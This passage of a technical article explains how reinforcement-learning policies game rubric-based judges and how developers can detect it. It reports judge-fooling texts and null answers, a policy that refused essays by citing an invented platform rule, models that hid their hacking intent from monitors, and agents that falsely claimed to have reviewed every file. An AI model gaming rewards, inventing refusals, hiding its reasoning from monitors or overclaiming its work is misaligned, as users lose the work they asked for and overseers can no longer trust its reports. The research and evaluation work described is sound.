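| Delete the key advice | Remove the warning about unlimited liability | Fall sharply |
| Add real substance | Explain what the liability could cost and propose a cap | Rise |

Simply restating the requirement can work, and *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes models that learned to do it. Late in training on rubric scores, the models claimed in their answers to have satisfied the rubric without doing the work. When a judge regraded the answers under instructions not to reward such claims alone, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

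Most of these edits add text, but an agent rewarded for economy is more likely to shorten its answers. The developer should test that too, by replacing the analysis of a clause with a stock sentence. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a similar edit for vagueness. In its example, the original answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers the risk of diabetes, while the edited one says that exercise helps with weight and supports health.

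A language model can write the edits, but it may change more than the developer asked for. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) tells the model to improve one attribute, preserve all the others, and then check that it has done so. *DynaCF* (2026) adds automatic checks that discard a copy if it is empty, identical to the original or too different in wording. For some kinds of task, it also discards copies that change a number. Numbers matter in contracts too, because paraphrasing ninety days as three months changes the deadline.

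### Results on 300 clinical cases

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applied this test to an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. These are the average changes, in points out of 100, under the ordinary weighted sum, under the same items in groups, and under ProRubric, which also rewrites the groups and adds failure clauses:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same items in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
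| Name an item | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, naming a specific item raised the score far more than a paraphrase did, with a 95% interval of 5.9 to 8.7 points for the gain. Deleting the key advice lowered the score by 0.9 points, which is no larger than the noise. If the two effects add up, an answer that drops the most important recommendation and names one more specific item scores 6.4 points higher.

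ProRubric's gain from naming could be zero, since its interval ran from −0.1 to +4.5. But even ProRubric deducted only 2.2 points when the key advice was deleted, likely in part because many of the untrained model's answers already failed the group containing that advice, so deleting it couldn't lower the group's score. Deletion tests are therefore more informative on answers that pass, and addition tests on answers that lack the item.

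The researchers ran the same kind of check on the general item that requires an answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. On this item, the training judge failed 54.0% of the original answers, 56.3% of the paraphrases, 57.1% of the answers without their key sentence and 81.7% of the answers with extra rubric terms. The item can therefore detect added material but not a missing decision.

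The naming result also partly predicted how training would turn out. The researchers ran the edit test on seven medical rewards and also trained on each of them. The weighted sum added the most points for naming and led to the lowest appropriateness after training. ProRubric with the general item added deducted 3.9 points for naming and led to the highest appropriateness. The other five rewards changed the score by between −0.3 and +3.0 points for naming, and their appropriateness results were within three points of one another, in no clear order. On this evidence, the edit test can identify a very bad reward but can't rank several reasonable ones.

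### Comparing naming with real additions

A gain of 7.3 points is easier to interpret beside the gain from doing more work. The researchers also added correct, relevant material that nobody had asked for to answers in four domains, and compared the two gains under the weighted sum:

| Domain | Name an item | Add unrequested substance | Naming as a share of substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | 32% |
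| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | 13% |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | 7%, not detectable |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −8%, not detectable |

A high ratio means that a mention earns much of the credit that real content would. Science looks safe by this standard, and 195 of its 300 naming edits left the score unchanged, compared with only 37 in medicine.

Yet appropriateness fell when models trained on the science rubrics. The ratio shows whether an answer can gain points from empty mentions, but not whether it can gain them from correct but unrequested substance. Such additions earned science answers 10.8 points and cut the share that passed a check for repetition and unhelpful material by 32 percentage points. A developer should look at the gain from unrequested substance as well as the ratio, and score the edited answers on a quality that the rubric leaves out. Even these checks don't fully predict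 what training will do. Writing, like science, had a low ratio and a large gain from unrequested substance, but its appropriateness rose after training.

An agent penalised for using tokens needs a stricter comparison, because naming an item also takes far fewer tokens than analysing it. If naming takes 15 tokens and analysing takes 200, as in the earlier worked example, naming gives more credit per token whenever the ratio is above 15 ÷ 200, or 7.5%. Even the 13% in dialogue is above that threshold, so naming would still give the agent more credit per token.

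The amount of added text can also distort the results. The researchers compared adding material at the end of an answer with working it into the middle. When the two versions contained different amounts of text, the domains appeared to differ by as much as 31 points. At equal lengths that difference disappeared, and in medicine the reward rose by 41.4 points with the material at the end and 40.3 with it in the middle.

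### Answers that ignore the request

Another test replaces the whole answer with a fixed text unrelated to the request. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the term "null model" for a program that always returns the same text. They first tried persuasive texts, such as a statement that the response meets every criterion, but the judge on AlpacaEval 2.0 preferred these less than 1% of the time.

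They then wrote a text that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, so that the judge confused it with the material to be compared. This text achieved a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%, and an automated search for better wording raised that to 86.5%. The best verified real model at the time had 57.5%. The same approach scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, two other benchmarks that used the same GPT-4 judge. Neither keeping the exact judging instructions secret nor filtering for improbable text stopped it.

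These results are for a judge from 2023, so they don't show how often a current one would fail. But a few failed attacks can be misleading, since a developer who had tried only the persuasive texts would have concluded that the judge was safe.

A year later, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that training could discover such texts without help. In a training run that collapsed, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge kept accepting them, even though it had the correct answer for comparison. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" alone as a correct answer 67.0% of the time, GPT-4o 28.9% and Claude 4 0.5%.

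The researchers then trained two new judges on 180,000 examples, including 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers. On that set of questions, the new judges accepted each of the ten empty replies at most 0.2% of the time. On another set, the larger judge still accepted a lone comma 5.1% of the time.

For an agent, the simplest fixed answer is to do nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that stopped immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, which simulates customer service. In some tasks the right action is to refuse a refund, which leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing produces the same result and passes. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that read a book chapter, stopped without writing the requested summary, and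 received full credit.

Such tests can take very little compute. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reran τ-bench's scoring program on edited records of earlier runs, without calling a model. An empty record passed 5 of 115 retail tasks. Corrupting one database change in a passing record cut its score from 1 to 0, as it should.

To test the contract floor, the developer could submit a blank review, a review that says "no issues found", and a review that repeats the same stock caveat under ten headings. The repeated caveat's average score over many contracts measures the false-credit rate, which the floor has to exceed. "No issues found" is right about most clauses, so the developer needs to check its score on the dangerous ones separately. Yu and colleagues add other kinds of bad answer, including one that discusses the method but never gives a result, a fluent one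 that is off topic, and a plausible one that is wrong.

### Searching for the cheapest answer that passes

Ordinary sampling can find failures nobody designed. The developer generates several hundred reviews of each test contract, discards those below the proposed minimum, and asks a lawyer to read the shortest of the rest. Selecting the shortest reviews that meet the minimum imitates the pressure of an efficiency reward, but training can also produce reviews that the untrained model would almost never write.

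A more aggressive search is to show a capable model the rubric and ask it to write a passing review with as little effort as possible. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics this way, though its attacker aimed for a high score rather than low effort. It used 150 tasks that call for a conclusion the evidence can't support. In one, the task is to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes, but the documents report no prevention trials. The model-written rubric gave credit for "0.0%", so the attacker's false answer scored 100 and an honest one scored 36. The attacker's unsupported answer scored at least as high as the honest one on 8% to 26% of tasks, depending on which of eleven models wrote the rubrics.

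Sampling without an attacker gave a more reassuring result. For each of 18 hard tasks, the researchers drew five ordinary answers and chose the one with the highest score. In the 13 tasks where at least one answer was honest, the highest-scoring answer was never dishonest. But five samples per task is a small number, and choosing the highest-scoring answer is a different test from choosing the shortest answer above a minimum score.

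Somebody also has to decide which passing answers are bad, and that decision can change the result more than the attack does. The success rate for the same 45 attacks was 33.3%, 66.7% or 75.6%, depending on which of three models checked them. For a contract review, a lawyer should make the final decision on at least a sample of the answers.

### When an attack or a repair counts

In *RubricArmor*, an attack succeeds only if the answer earns full marks and a separate judge confirms that it has a serious defect. The system accepts a repair only if the same answer then loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the valid items remain intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted change. For a minimum requirement, the answer should have to reach the minimum instead of earning full marks.

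Rubrics repaired this way picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. A version of the method that looked for weaknesses without writing out a bad answer reached only 71.7%, so most of the gain evidently came from submitting an answer and seeing whether it passed.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar step. A model writes deliberately weak answers whose defects the rubric may miss. A reviewer who sees only the task and the answer then lists the defects, which become new rubric items. This raised the rank correlation with experts' rubrics from 0.362 to 0.388. After another step that looked for omissions, removing items that a weak or evasive answer could satisfy raised the correlation to 0.408. These correlations are still low, and Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts review the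 finished rubrics.

### A worked decision

Suppose the developer proposes a minimum score of 75 out of 100 for the contract review and sets the following limits before scoring anything. All the numbers are invented. Paraphrases move the average score by one point, so the developer lets edits that add nothing useful move it by up to two.

| Test | Limit | First rubric | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
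| Complete reviews that pass | at least 95% | 96% | 95% |
| Name a clause without analysing it | at most +2 | +6 | +1 |
| Claim to have covered every clause | at most +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Add a stock caveat | at most +2 | +4 | +1 |
| Recommend a needless audit | at most +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Explain a dangerous clause that the review had missed | at least +10 | +12 | +20 |
| Reviews that still pass without the liability warning | at most 5% | 71% | 3% |
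| Contracts on which ten stock caveats pass | at most 5% | 64% | 0% |
| Cheapest passing reviews that a lawyer rejects | 0 of 60 | 38 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The first rubric fails five of the nine tests. The developer could raise the minimum to 90, but suppose that only 4% of the stock reviews and 55% of the complete ones would then pass. No threshold separates the two well enough, so the fault is in the measure. The developer rewrites the items so that only a specific finding meets them, and gives the liability clause its own minimum. The revised rubric passes every test.

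A good result on one test shouldn't make up for a failure on another, or the acceptance rule would have the same weakness as a weighted sum. The developer should also repeat the tests on new contracts after revising the rubric, because the revision may block only the attacks that prompted it.

The last row uses one review from each of 60 contracts. If 5% of such reviews were unacceptable, the chance of finding none in 60 would be slightly under 5%. With 20 contracts, finding none would be consistent with a true rate of almost 14%.

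### What the tests can miss

The edits cover only tricks that somebody has thought of. An automated attacker searches more widely, but it may miss the same tricks as the judge, especially if both come from the same model family.

The tests also can't show how quickly a policy will learn to exploit a weakness during training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes and recorded the first step at which at least half of the policy's attempts exploited a loophole. Some policies that cheated more often before training took longer to reach that point, while others that had rarely cheated discovered the loophole and soon used it widely. The same starting policy also gave very different results when the researchers changed the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of attempts per problem.

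An exploit that appears once in a thousand samples may therefore matter more than one that appears once in fifty. Deng and colleagues predicted the typical takeover point to within about 11%, but only by learning from smaller training runs in which the policy had already found the loophole and a program could detect it.

Training also changes the answers that the tests depend on. Answers often grow much longer, for example, and a judge that handles short answers correctly may miss a deletion in a long one. The developer can check whether the measure still works by repeating the edits, with the same limits, on answers from a partly trained policy.

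## Watching a training run for signs of gaming

Tests on an untrained policy can't show which weaknesses it will learn to exploit during training, so the developer also has to monitor the run. The training judge's score is unreliable because it can rise either when the policy improves or when it fools the judge. Developers usually have a reference judge regrade a sample of the same answers at regular intervals. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the reference judge's score stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge's mistakes.

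Mahmoud and colleagues saw this when they trained a medical model using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a cheap model that had agreed with their reference panel on 82.9% of criteria before training. The judge's score rose until nearly the end of the run. The panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then stopped improving and ended at 0.36. The score on HealthBench, which has its own rubrics and used a different judge, followed a similar pattern, rising from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and slipping to 0.277 by step 450. When they trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the more accurate judge described earlier, the HealthBench score rose to 0.319 and stayed near it.

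### How much of the new credit is false

Average scores mix what the policy could already do with what it has just learned. To isolate the new learning, Mahmoud and colleagues compare checkpoints, which are saved versions of the policy, 25 steps apart. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credits it at one checkpoint but did not at the checkpoint before. They then calculate:

*exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria*

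Suppose the judge newly credits a contract review for clauses 2, 4 and 5, worth one point each, and for clause 9, worth three. Clause 7 doesn't count because the judge had already credited it. If the whole panel rejects the credit for clauses 4 and 9, the exploitation rate is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. If one panel model accepts clause 9, the rate drops to 1 ÷ 6, or 17%. The rate is a cautious estimate because it counts a credit as exploitation only when all three panel models reject it.

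| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, the panel rejected about two thirds of the credit the policy was newly earning. A larger policy didn't help. For models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rejected share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel scored their answers higher overall.

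A rise in the rate is more informative than its level, because the rate can be well above zero even when the policy is learning nothing. Answers vary from one sample to the next, so some criteria become newly credited by chance, and an unreliable judge will credit some of those wrongly.

The level also depends on how accurate the panel is. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with about 3,200 expert verdicts in each domain, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement out of 100 that gives passes and failures equal weight. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and GPT-OSS-120B scored about the same, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. When the panel overrules GPT-OSS-120B, it is unclear which of them is wrong, so some of the 15–28% may be the panel's mistakes. The evidence that GPT-4o-mini is the one in error is stronger, because it scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

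### Three mistakes that judges make

For each false credit in these runs, GPT-5.4 compared the training judge's explanation with the panel's and wrote a sentence on what had gone wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the results into three groups, illustrated here with the supply contract:

| The judge's mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | The item asks for the notice period and the cost of missing it. The review gives only the period. |
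| Infers something that the answer never states | 34.6% | The item asks for a warning that liability is unlimited. The review says only that the firm bears the supplier's losses. |
| Matches the topic or a related idea instead of the claim | 29.4% | The item asks for the ninety-day deadline. The review discusses renewal in general terms. |

The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training, or between domains or judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of them as GPT-OSS-120B. A developer who reads a sample of false credits from an early checkpoint should therefore see most of the kinds of mistake that become more common later in training.

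Better instructions may not prevent these grading errors. The judge was already told to reject a criterion unless the answer met every part of it, yet the most common specific error, at 32.9%, was accepting one part and overlooking another. Splitting such criteria into separate items addresses the problem more directly.

### A signal that needs no second judge

Regrading is expensive. With 300 test requests and three panel models, each checkpoint takes 900 calls to leading models even if one call covers a whole rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper check, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy being trained. At each checkpoint, the developer does the following:

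1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each test request.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives those answers while it can see the rubric.
3. Remove the rubric and calculate the average again for the same answers.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it.

If the averages are −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. Without the rubric, the policy then assigns each token of a rubric-guided answer, on average, about 74% of the probability it assigns with the rubric. A gap of −0.1 would raise that to about 90%. As the gap approaches zero, the policy becomes about as likely to write rubric-guided answers without the rubric as with it.

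Rubric-guided answers are a sensible target because models write good ones even before training. The panel gave the untrained model's rubric-guided answers 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science, well above what the policies trained with the weaker judge scored at any point without seeing the rubric. A trick that fools only the training judge doesn't bring the policy's answers closer to the rubric-guided ones. That gap narrowed throughout the run with the stronger judge, but with the weaker judge it stalled or widened after around the middle.

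Within each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, but any two curves that climb and then flatten will correlate strongly, so the timing is more convincing. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. Across the three sizes of policy, stopping when the gap was smallest would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 points out of 100 below its peak, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training judge's peak.

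The gap can't reveal faults that the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the gap kept closing even though judges without the rubric ended up preferring the untrained model. An efficiency reward might also distort the gap by making the rubric-guided answers shorter and less complete, so that the policy is approaching a worse target. Mahmoud and colleagues confirmed that the rubric-guided answers stayed good in two runs, but neither run penalised tokens. A developer who does penalise tokens should occasionally have a reference judge grade the rubric-guided answers too.

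### Planting a weakness to see when gaming starts

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when gaming began, so it is hard to tell whether an alarm went off in time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with CHERRL, a training setup with a known weakness built into the judging. One judge gives the answer an ordinary score. Another adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contains a planted feature, such as a particular word or a sentence praising the answer. The policy trains on the total, but the researchers record the ordinary score and the bonus separately.

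The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on instruction-following and health questions, with four planted preferences for each. The model learned to exploit the preference in six of the eight runs. To date the onset of exploitation, the researchers tracked how much the bonus for the planted feature added to the average score and how often the feature appeared among the top-scoring answers. They defined onset as the first step at which both measures exceeded their thresholds. Because any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, they tried twelve pairs and used the most common onset step, with the earliest and latest as a range.

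The onset varied from step 68 to step 478. Much of the difference seems to depend on how often the feature already accompanied good work. The researchers measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 when the feature is more common in good answers than in poor ones. For example, if a friendly closing line appears in 20 of 100 good answers and 10 of 100 poor ones, the odds are 20 to 80 and 10 to 90, so the odds ratio is 2.25.

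| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Onset (range) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
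| Health | Friendly phrases | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 |

Within each task, the policy found tricks with higher odds ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces everything in a good answer, so features that tend to appear in good answers become more common even before the bonus has much effect. With only three runs per task, the pattern is plausible but not established. If it holds for contract reviews, restatement should appear early and self-praise later, because good reviews often restate a clause before analysing it.

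Gaming spread quickly once it started. In five of the six runs, the trick's frequency rose by at least 40% within the next 100 steps, so a developer who checks every few hundred steps could miss the whole transition. The format trick spread more slowly, probably because it was harder for the model to produce. When asked directly for each feature, the model produced the required format 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time.

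A general benchmark might not have revealed the damage. Training on instructions with the self-praise bonus cut the model's score on IFBench, an instruction-following test that programs can grade, from 31.7 to 23.7. Training without the bonus raised it to 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising model scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3.

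### Finding the onset from the logs

The last column of the table comes from an agent that Wang and colleagues built to read training logs. It has access to the requests, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It usually starts by comparing early and late answers, guesses what trick has appeared, and measures how common the trick is at several points in between. It then reads answers from the steps where the trick becomes more common.

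The best version, which used Qwen3.5-plus, placed the onset inside the reference range in four runs and missed it by five or six steps in the other two. Each run cost about five US cents. A general coding agent using the same model missed the ranges by 80 steps in total, compared with 11 for the best version. A simpler monitor read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. It raised no alarm in three of the six runs, and showing it the scores didn't help. An answer with a friendly closing line looks normal by itself, and the problem becomes visible only when nearly every answer late in training has one.

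The agent identified when the change happened more accurately than what the change was. In the run that rewarded friendly phrases, its estimate of the timing was only seven steps late, but it described the trick as padding with commentary about the answer rather than with friendly phrases. A developer who relied on that description might fix the wrong part of the rubric.

The evaluation covered only the six runs where gaming occurred, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The planted tricks also leave visible text. When an agent skimps on a contract review, the only sign may be missing analysis, and Wang and colleagues didn't test that case.

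A person can use the same method without the agent. An early version of the agent compared only the first and last checkpoints and reported that the gaming began at step 631, where the trick was already obvious. It had actually started around step 116. Wang and colleagues recommend collecting answers from before the trick was common, from the period when it spread, and from later in the run to show that it persisted and still earned reward.

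### When the reference judge is fooled too

All of these checks except the self-internalization gap depend on some judge that the policy hasn't learned to deceive. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a policy can deceive a judge it never trained against. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and trained smaller judges to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then trained policies against each smaller judge.

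With the judges that scored immediately, the training score climbed to nearly 9 while the reference score eventually fell, which is the familiar pattern. Larger judges only delayed the divergence. With the judges that reasoned first, both scores rose. The reference score improved slowly until around step 700 to 1,000 and then rose sharply, which would look like a breakthrough on a chart.

The researchers then read 100 answers from one of these policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same strategy throughout. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the policy replied that platform rules prohibited it from writing text. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented rule banning exactly this request. The answer contained no essay, but the reference judge gave such answers high scores.

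The trick also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares answers, the policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers reached 86.2% there. The researchers rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times and included rules aimed at this exact pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

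Whether the reference judge catches gaming seems to depend on how the training judge was trained. The judges that reasoned first had learned by imitating the reference judge's written reasoning, so they may have picked up its blind spots too. When Liu and colleagues trained similar judges without that imitation, the policies fooled the training judge, but the reference judge caught them. A reference judge is therefore a better check if it comes from a different model family and had no role in producing the training judge. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, which may help explain why one trick worked on both.

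A developer shouldn't rely on independence alone, though. A person reading the answers would have noticed the refused essay at once, so if both scores suddenly start rising faster, someone should read a few dozen answers before accepting the result.

### Training against the alarm

Another way to watch a run is to read the policy's written reasoning, which sometimes includes an explicit plan to take a shortcut. Penalising the policy for such plans can make its cheating harder to detect. *OpenAI Scientists' Efforts to Make an AI Lie and Cheat Less Backfired* (Landymore) describes OpenAI's attempt to do this in 2025. Before the penalty, the model's reasoning included lines such as "Let's hack", and a monitoring model caught them easily. After the penalty, the model still cheated on coding tasks but no longer wrote down its intent, so the monitor missed the cheating.

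thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's policy of not training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Google still uses what the monitors find to fix faulty training environments. thezvi thinks this hasn't yet applied enough pressure to do much harm, but that reading models' reasoning is getting less reliable for other reasons.

A model's reasoning can hide gaming even when nobody penalises it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, models that had learned to exploit a faulty scoring system disclosed this in fewer than 2% of cases. The study tested models from early 2025, and the rate may differ for newer ones. Reasoning that mentions no shortcuts is weak evidence of honest work unless the developer has measured how often that model admits to taking them. An efficiency reward could make gaming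 even harder to detect, because penalising every token encourages the model to write less reasoning for a monitor to read.

The same problem can affect a reference judge, more slowly. Suppose the developer stops a run whenever the reference score falls, repairs the rubric, and restarts, doing this ten times before a run looks good. The reference score was never part of the reward, but the developer has still selected for a run that scores well on it. Having lawyers grade a set of reviews only once, after the developer has chosen the final policy, would provide a check that those decisions hadn't influenced.

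### Signs specific to a quality floor

These experiments trained policies to maximise a score, so the warning sign was a training score that rose too far. A policy that only has to meet a floor may never show that sign; the reference score may fall while the training judge's score stays flat. The signs below are inferences from how constrained training works, and nobody has yet tested them in a published run.

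The exploitation rate could miss much of this gaming. Suppose the judge credits clause 9 for a real analysis at one checkpoint and for a stock sentence at the next. The rate doesn't include the stock sentence because the clause isn't newly credited. Under an efficiency reward, this kind of replacement could be the main form of gaming. A developer using a floor should therefore also calculate what share of all credit, old and new, the reference panel rejects at each checkpoint.

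The developer can also compare the multiplier λ with the number of tokens that honest work takes per unit of completeness. In the earlier worked example, properly reviewing a clause takes 200 tokens and adds 0.095 to expected completeness, so it is worthwhile only when λ is above about 2,100 (200 ÷ 0.095). At a floor of 0.75, λ settles near 190 with the judge that gives 80% false credit, but must reach about 2,470 with the one that gives 20%. If λ levels off at 190, the agent is getting its credit with less than a tenth of the tokens that honest reviewing should take.

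A low λ can have innocent causes. The agent may have learned to review clauses in far fewer tokens, or the floor may be so low that ordinary answers already exceed it. Early in a run, λ may also be low because the efficiency reward hasn't yet changed much. The comparison is most useful once λ and token use have both settled. A sudden drop in λ after a long climb also deserves attention, because it means the agent has found an easier way to meet the floor. Reading reviews from before and after the drop should show whether the agent learned to review more efficiently or to game the floor.

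If the floor applies to each review separately, scores will tend to bunch just above the threshold. An honest agent rewarded for economy would produce the same bunching, so the developer has to regrade the bunched reviews with the reference judge. If the training judge gives nearly all of them 0.8 while the reference judge's scores range from 0 to 0.8, many are probably passing because the training judge gave them credit they didn't earn. If the floor applies to an average, individual scores may not bunch, and the developer should check whether difficult contracts score lower than simple ones.

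The developer wants token use to fall while measured quality stays constant, so that alone isn't evidence of gaming. It becomes suspicious when the agent uses fewer tokens than the work requires. The developer can use the logs to track the share of credited clauses whose files the agent opened. Token use should also vary with the contract, because a long bespoke agreement takes more tokens to review than a short standard one, whereas writing ten stock sentences takes the same number for both. If token use stops varying with the contract's length and difficulty while measured completeness holds steady, the agent has probably switched to a template.

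## Checking a single finished piece of work

An evaluator with one finished review can't look for trends across a training run. But the evaluator has the agent's log and can read the contract, which makes four checks possible:

1. List what the agent says it did, and match each claim to the log.
2. Remove repeated, restated and generic text, and ask whether the user loses anything.
3. Score the review on criteria that somebody wrote without seeing it or the training rubric.
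4. Examine a random sample of items in depth.

### Matching claims to the log

Suppose the review of the supply contract makes four claims that depend on what the agent did, and the log shows that it opened six of the ten files.

| Claim in the review | What the log shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I examined all ten clauses" | The agent opened clauses 1 to 6 | False |
| "Clause 9 is a standard indemnity" | No tool call returned any text from clause 9 | Unsupported |
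| "The payment terms match the purchase order" | The agent opened the payment clause but never the purchase order | Unsupported |
| "I searched for legal limits on automatic renewal" | One search on that subject, with relevant results | True, but only a dependence test could show whether the results mattered |

A tool call that names a file doesn't prove that the agent saw its contents. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) had agents review collections of 100 to 519 files, and counted a file as opened only if a tool returned at least one line that appears in no other file. In one run, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments program, but compiling a module doesn't show the agent its code, and the agent had never opened 85 of them.

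Even this rule is lenient, because in 17.8% of the runs where the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines. To check that the agent read a dangerous clause, the evaluator should therefore look in the log for the clause's key sentence, such as the one that makes the firm's liability unlimited.

The log can also be incomplete. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find problems in records of real coding sessions. The model sometimes wrongly attributed problems to the agent because the records left out project files or tool calls. Some products also store subagents' tool calls separately, and an agent needs no tool call to read a clause that the user pasted into the request. The evaluator needs a third verdict, "can't tell", for claims that can't be checked against the log.

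Sometimes an agent does real work but claims too much for it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, classified 339 claims that coding agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them, and found that 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded its changes to the wrong place. Another reported that a new fix was running and healthy, but the health check had tested the previous version. The evaluator should therefore check that the evidence covers the same item, version and conditions as the claim.

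### How often agents report work they did not do

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its Codex coding agent sometimes falsely claimed to have finished extremely difficult or impossible tasks, according to Fortune (2026). In one example, a user asked it to change code that didn't exist.

Smyth and colleagues found the same behaviour on tasks that agents could have finished. They ran twelve models a total of 1,140 times on five reviews of documents or code, and asked each agent what its review had covered. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In those 774 incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed full coverage 52.8% of the time, didn't mention the gap 27.5% of the time and admitted it 19.6% of the time. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 mathematical proofs and reported reading all 240 in full.

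Requiring agents to use subagents raised the average share of files opened from 86.9% to 97.3%. Among incomplete reviews, the share that claimed full coverage or hid the gap rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. But far fewer reviews were incomplete, so the number of misleading reviews fell from about 276 to 183 out of 600.

Smyth and colleagues chose demanding reviews because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims. Yang and colleagues instead checked 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them. Tang and colleagues studied 16,118 episodes in which developers corrected an agent or objected to its work, and found that 22.6% involved the agent misreporting its progress.

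The developers' own figures can be much lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the final message contradicted the agent's actions in 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's training episodes, compared with 0.59% for the older Claude Opus 4.6 in the same environments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra on coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty. When a search tool was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to say so ten times as often.

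These rates differ partly because they measure different things. Anthropic's classifier flags only clear contradictions, and its total includes every episode in which the agent did what it said. Yang and colleagues count any unsupported claim in a report, including a wrong number. None of these figures predicts how often a contract agent will make false claims, so an evaluator who needs that rate should check a batch of the agent's own logs.

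### Removing text that adds nothing

Next, the evaluator can make a copy of the review and delete repetition, restatements of the request, and sentences that would be true of nearly any contract. Someone who knows what the firm needs then compares the two versions. If the firm would make the same decisions with either one, the evaluator should score the shorter version.

For example, the review may include this passage: "Clause 7 deals with renewal. The agreement renews for successive two-year periods unless the customer gives ninety days' notice. Renewal terms can have significant commercial consequences." After deletion, only the middle sentence remains. The firm needs that fact, but the shorter version makes it obvious that the review has no advice on what to do about it.

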